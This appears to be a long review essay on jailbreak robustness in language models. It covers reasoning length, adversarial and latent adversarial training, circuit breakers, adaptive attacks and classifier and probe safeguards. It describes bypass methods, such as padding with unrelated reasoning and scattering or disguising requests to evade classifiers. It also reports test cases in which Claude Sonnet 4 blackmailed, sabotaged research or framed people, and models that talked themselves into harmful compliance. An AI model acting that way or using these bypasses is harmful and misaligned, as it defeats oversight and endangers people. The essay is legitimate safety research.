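Yin and colleagues used the size of the drop to choose training data for a repair. For each of 40,000 safety examples, they computed

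misalignment = (refusal score during the reasoning) − (refusal score at the end)

and fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest values. On JailbreakBench, the attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for the distilled Llama model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the distilled Qwen model. Training on all 40,000 examples did slightly better, with rates of 2.5% and 1.0%. The table of results has no comparison with 700 random examples, so the selection method may deserve only part of the credit. It includes two tests of general ability, where the losses were small, but no test of over-refusal.

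Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so in these models further reasoning seemed to make the answer less safe.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

The best evidence that longer reasoning improves safety comes from tasks with clear rules. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model was instructed to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker placed text meant to cause a wrong answer. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained malicious instructions. OpenAI had not trained the models against these attacks.

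Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at the other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

But an automated attacker could usually get an answer that the judge counted as harmful within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the malicious purpose and asked for general information, which OpenAI's policy might allow even though the judge counted it as harmful. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't resolve this kind of ambiguity in the rule itself.

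In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning off or prompting the model to continue. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document in about 75% of cases, up from 35% with the shortest. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length.

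Longer reasoning becomes a disadvantage if an attacker can read it, because the small risk at each token adds up, as it does over repeated jailbreak attempts. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the overall chance would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens are not independent, but longer reasoning was also less safe when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself. Its safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

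*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, because they can follow their safety rules on inputs closer to their training data. If so, a long chain of thought would do little to fix weak safeguards.

Reasoning about an unrelated task can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Zhao, Fu and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated reasoning in Qwen3-14B from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, the model's activity along the refusal direction weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. They saw a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b. Attacks that exploited this weakness succeeded on at least 94% of requests to four commercial models from 2025. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort did not reliably protect it. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal setting, 76%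 at low and 68% at high.

This doesn't contradict the flat results from Wu and colleagues, whose models used the extra tokens to reason about the request itself. Unrelated reasoning may work like an adversarial suffix that draws attention away from the harmful words, so the subject of the reasoning probably matters more than its length.

A model's reasoning can also lead it to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that did this without any adversarial prompt, after training on harmless reasoning tasks. As they reasoned, they came to treat the request as less harmful than they had at first. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely fixed the problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite attacks that exploit the reasoning a model uses to apply its policy. Some draw that reasoning into justifying a harmful answer,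 and others plant text in the prompt that the model mistakes for its own reasoning.

### Open models and the strongest closed ones

Comparing versions of the same model with and without reasoning tests the effect of reasoning more directly. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) placed harmful requests in short comics and tested 20 models that accept images. They counted an attack as successful if any of the comics for a request worked. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the success rate was 93.5% without reasoning and 92.0% with it. For the 235-billion-parameter version, it was 86.0% without reasoning and 91.5% with it. The reasoning versions also refused more harmless comics, 7% compared with 2% for the small model and 10% compared with none for the large one.

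Among closed models, the rate was 39.0% for GPT-5.1 and 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures don't show how much reasoning helped either model, since Tan and colleagues had no matching versions without reasoning to compare them with. The automated judges made many errors on a sample that people had labelled, so the rates are approximate.

The studies that examined the internals of reasoning models all used open models, mostly with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues note that their experiment can't be run on proprietary models because the developers don't release the unaltered reasoning. Of the models studied, gpt-oss-20b is probably the best guide to OpenAI's closed models because its training was similar. It decides gradually whether to refuse, which is a reason to doubt that a single opening sentence controls refusal in the strongest closed models. But its refusal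 signal also weakened during long unrelated reasoning, and the successful attacks on commercial models suggest that closed models share this weakness.

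## Hardening a model whose shortcuts are not known in advance

Using recovery examples, shrinking a suffix's attention and masking a guard's components all depended on somebody finding the weakness first. A developer about to release a model doesn't know which words, tenses or positions it relies on, and nobody can list every possibility. Several methods try to harden the model without that knowledge, either by training it against the worst inputs a search can find or by putting separate safeguards around it.

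### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, reduces the loss on the worst version of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a request, y is the right response (a refusal, say) and A(x) is the set of all altered versions of x that an attacker might send. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who searches for the version on which the model does worst. The outer minimum represents the developer, who changes the weights so that the model responds correctly even to that version. Training alternates between these two steps.

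The developer doesn't have to identify the cue, because the search looks for any prompt that currently gets past the model. If a model refuses only when it sees a certain word, a search over rewordings will soon find prompts that omit the word, and the rule will no longer produce a low training loss.

But this training protects the model only against the kinds of changes included in A(x). If the search covers suffixes but not rewordings, the model can keep a shortcut that depends on a single word. For example, training R2D2 against suffixes did not protect it from requests reworded in the past tense.

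The inner search is also difficult for text because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly in the direction of the gradient, as pixels can. Suffix searches have to try many replacement tokens, so they are slow and usually stop at a fairly bad input rather than the worst one. A model can then reach a low loss because the search is weak.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training moves the attack inside the network. If h is the part of the network below some layer and g is the part above it, the developer solves

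min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

where δ is a vector added to the residual stream and ε limits its length. Activations can change by small amounts, so the gradient is useful again. Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 for failures that a developer can't foresee. The text that triggers such a failure may be very hard to find, while a change in activations that has the same effect may be easy to find.

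A toy example shows how this could help with an unknown cue. Suppose a model has one internal signal for a cue and another for harm, both equal to 1 on the harmful training requests. The model refuses when a weighted sum of the signals is above 1. The worst perturbation of length 1 to the signals lowers this sum by the length of the weight vector.

| Weights on cue and harm | Harmful request | Same request, worst perturbation | Harmful request without the cue | Harmless request with the cue |
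|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |

A model using either rule refuses the ordinary harmful request, so ordinary training does not favor one rule over the other. Under perturbation, only a model using the rule with equal weights still refuses. That model also refuses when an attacker removes the cue, even though the developer did not know the cue in advance.

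The last column is less encouraging. Both rules refuse a harmless request that contains the cue, so basing the decision on more signals doesn't remove the influence of the bad one.

Choosing ε is also difficult. If it is too small, real attacks will move the activations further than training did. If it is too large, the perturbation can make a harmless request's activations resemble those of a harmful one, and the model may learn to ignore the difference between the two.

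### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues, who introduced circuit breakers in 2024, stopped trying to anticipate attacks and aimed at the harmful answer itself. However a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model still has to form the internal states that it needs to write harmful text. A circuit breaker disrupts those states. In simplified form, the training loss is

a × max(0, cos(old, new)) on harmful text + b × ‖old − new‖ on ordinary text

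where "old" and "new" are the activations of the original model and the model in training, and a and b are constants. The cosine term reaches zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The other term keeps the model's activity on ordinary text unchanged.

A model trained this way often breaks off into nonsense instead of refusing politely. The disruption can happen anywhere in an answer, so the method also addresses the problem of safeguards that cover only the first few words. But the model still learns what counts as harmful from two collections of text, and it could tell them apart by something other than harm.

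### Attackers who know about the defence

Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers both did well in 2024 against the automated attacks of the time, but those attacks had mostly been built for undefended models. Testing a new defence on old attacks is a lot like testing a shortcut on data from the same source as its training set, because a good score is weak evidence of performance under other conditions. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it.

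Both methods did much worse once attackers adapted. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who attacked defended models over several messages succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests. The reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were below 10%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. For the majority of the defences, the originally reported rates were near zero.

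The attackers in these tests had time, skill or computing power that a casual user lacks, so the defences may still have made attacks harder. But they did not make the models robust, and the low attack success rates originally reported underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

### Safe data and unsafe conclusions

Another way to avoid guessing the cue is to keep harmful material out of pretraining, so that a jailbreak has no harmful knowledge to draw out. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this with small models in an invented world of drugs and their effects. The only harmful content was text about which drug would cause a given injury. They allowed text about side effects because patients need it.

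Even with the harmful text removed, prefilling succeeded 30.6% of the time, and harmless fine-tuning brought the rate of harmful answers to 43.2%. The models had learned which drug has which side effect and could work backwards from a side effect to the drug that causes it. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

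Li and colleagues instead inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of the pretraining text, so the model would learn to check itself as it writes. This cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with accuracy at 75.0%. The prefilling test included a false "safe" verdict, at least a simple attempt at an adapted attack. The method also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text more resistant to prefilling, suffixes and fine-tuning.

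Qwen3Guard 0.6B labeled the web text. Feng and colleagues found that a refusal phrase misled this guard, among others, somewhat more easily than a neutral sentence did. A model that learns to check itself from a guard's labels may well learn the guard's shortcuts too.

### Whether training teaches the principle or another cue

If a model understood why a request was harmful, its developer wouldn't need to know which cues it relied on in order to harden it. Many researchers have therefore tried training models on explanations of why requests are harmful.

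Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that ordinary refusals involve very little reasoning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Mistral model, they disabled the early attention heads that best distinguished true from false answers to reasoning problems. The accuracy of probes for correct reasoning fell to about chance, while the accuracy of probes for safety stayed close to 100%. The researchers conclude that the models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful.

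That goes too far. The probes show that the distinction between safe and unsafe text survived, and a person can also recognise a plainly harmful request without working through an argument. The result does suggest that the models weren't using those heads to recognise harm.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-2-7B model in four ways and measured how often attacks succeeded, averaged over plain and disguised harmful requests.

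| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| General examples | 39.7% |
| General and safety examples | 26.0% |
| General examples with written reasoning | 28.5% |
| General and safety examples with written reasoning | 7.6% |

Training on reasoning and safety examples together worked far better than training on either alone, and the four models had nearly the same average scores on general tasks. But a model trained on written reasoning also reasons before it answers, so some of the improvement may come from that extra reasoning rather than from a principle learned in training. The drop from 39.7% to 28.5% without any safety examples also suggests this.

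*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on this question, although it covers a model's own misconduct rather than jailbreaks. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took such actions 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained its values more often in the new set. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%, and adding more data reduced it to about 1%.

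Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a dataset much less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. They needed 3 million tokens of it, compared with about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

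The researchers also ran a broader automated audit with situations unlike the training examples. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. The same seems to have happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

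Giving reasons clearly helped on the original test, but the audit doesn't quite show that reasons generalise and examples don't. The advice data differed from the test-like data in the situation as well as in the reasoning, and the larger test-like set seems to have included reasons too. The improvement on the audit may have come from the reasons, the unfamiliar setting or the combination of the two.

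Two smaller findings look very much like shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When the researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed, its behaviour on the tests improved somewhat faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same.

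Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

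### Classifiers around the model

A developer who can't make the model reliable can use separate guard models to check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guard models trained on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

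The main threat was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by red-teamers (people paid or invited to find its weaknesses), but it refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required about 23% more computation.

The classifiers also had a weakness, because one checked the prompt and another checked the answer, but neither checked the two together. Attackers could scatter a request through a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. These disguises also made the model less capable. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, but the difference between the two lower scores suggests that an attacker could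 find a disguise that reduces capability less.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer alongside the prompt. They then reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a smaller classifier, and finally with a probe on the model's own activations.

Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much computing power each version used relative to the original design.

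| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

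Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that running the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

The savings are beyond doubt, but the falling rates are weaker evidence of improved robustness than they appear. Assuming queries are independent, red-teamers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries if the last system were as weak as the one before it. If it were as weak as the original design, the chance would have been about 12%. The guarded model, the questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed along the way.

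Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the difference doesn't come from the new architecture. A bounty programme also samples only some attackers. Experts working outside it, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers.

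### Probes as a defence

The probe in the last system is a linear classifier like the one Yin and colleagues used to track refusal, but it scores harm and takes the activations from every layer as input. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

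Two changes to the probe's training made it much better. It averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one alarming word can't trigger it. The loss also gives most weight to the tokens where the probe gives the highest harm scores. Each label describes the whole exchange, so without that weighting, an innocent opening that could lead to either a harmful or a harmless answer would get contradictory labels.

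Attacks got past the probe roughly 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to beat the probe, so this was not an adaptive test. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, and it may be reacting partly to technical vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* found that probes for malicious requests depended on telltale words, and this would be a milder form of the same problem.

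Probes may nevertheless become more important, because a monitor that only reads text will miss any reasoning the model does not write out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### When a second safeguard helps

Adding an imperfect safeguard to another imperfect one seems obviously useful, but the benefit depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose that two safeguards each miss a share p of attacks, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

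p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that pass both | At least one success in 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 88% |

If two guards always fail on the same inputs, the second adds nothing. Two guards that both classify text as safe when it contains a refusal phrase come close to this for any attack that uses such a phrase, however accurate each appears when tested alone. A guard with a completely different weakness would help, even if it were no more accurate.

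Diverse safeguards also block more harmless requests than similar ones do, unless the developer combines their scores and sets a new threshold. If each of two safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and either one can block a request, together they block nearly 2% when their mistakes are independent and 1% when they coincide.

Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. On recorded attacks, these scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The pair also stopped more attacks than two classifiers did and used less compute. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the decision depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

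The lower correlation is a little surprising, because the probe was trained on labels from another classifier of the same family. Reading activations instead of text evidently gave it somewhat different information. But the measured correlation does not guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker, who would look for inputs on which both fail.

### Results from the models of 2026

Anthropic's strongest public models now rely heavily on this kind of layering. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company deliberately made the safeguards cautious, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described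 one underlying model released under two levels of safeguards.

The separation changes what counts as a successful jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, also said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

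A different jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". This is a good result for a repair aimed at a known attack, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which was released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The model's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking.

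The underlying model, tested as Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, though it rarely refused harmless ones. In conversations of several messages, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Adding the safety instructions from Anthropic's chat service improved both results. A low jailbreak rate for the complete product is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost its shortcuts.

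The classifiers also measurably reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models share the same weights, but cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score by reacting to unrelated tasks. This is the same over-refusal problem, now in the classifiers instead of the model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker fallback model, so a safeguard that passes a request to another model also depends on that model's defences.

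*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* provides the most relevant results from outside Anthropic. It reports that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and the Fable models. The older defences also failed against adaptive attacks, but these newer models failed much less often.
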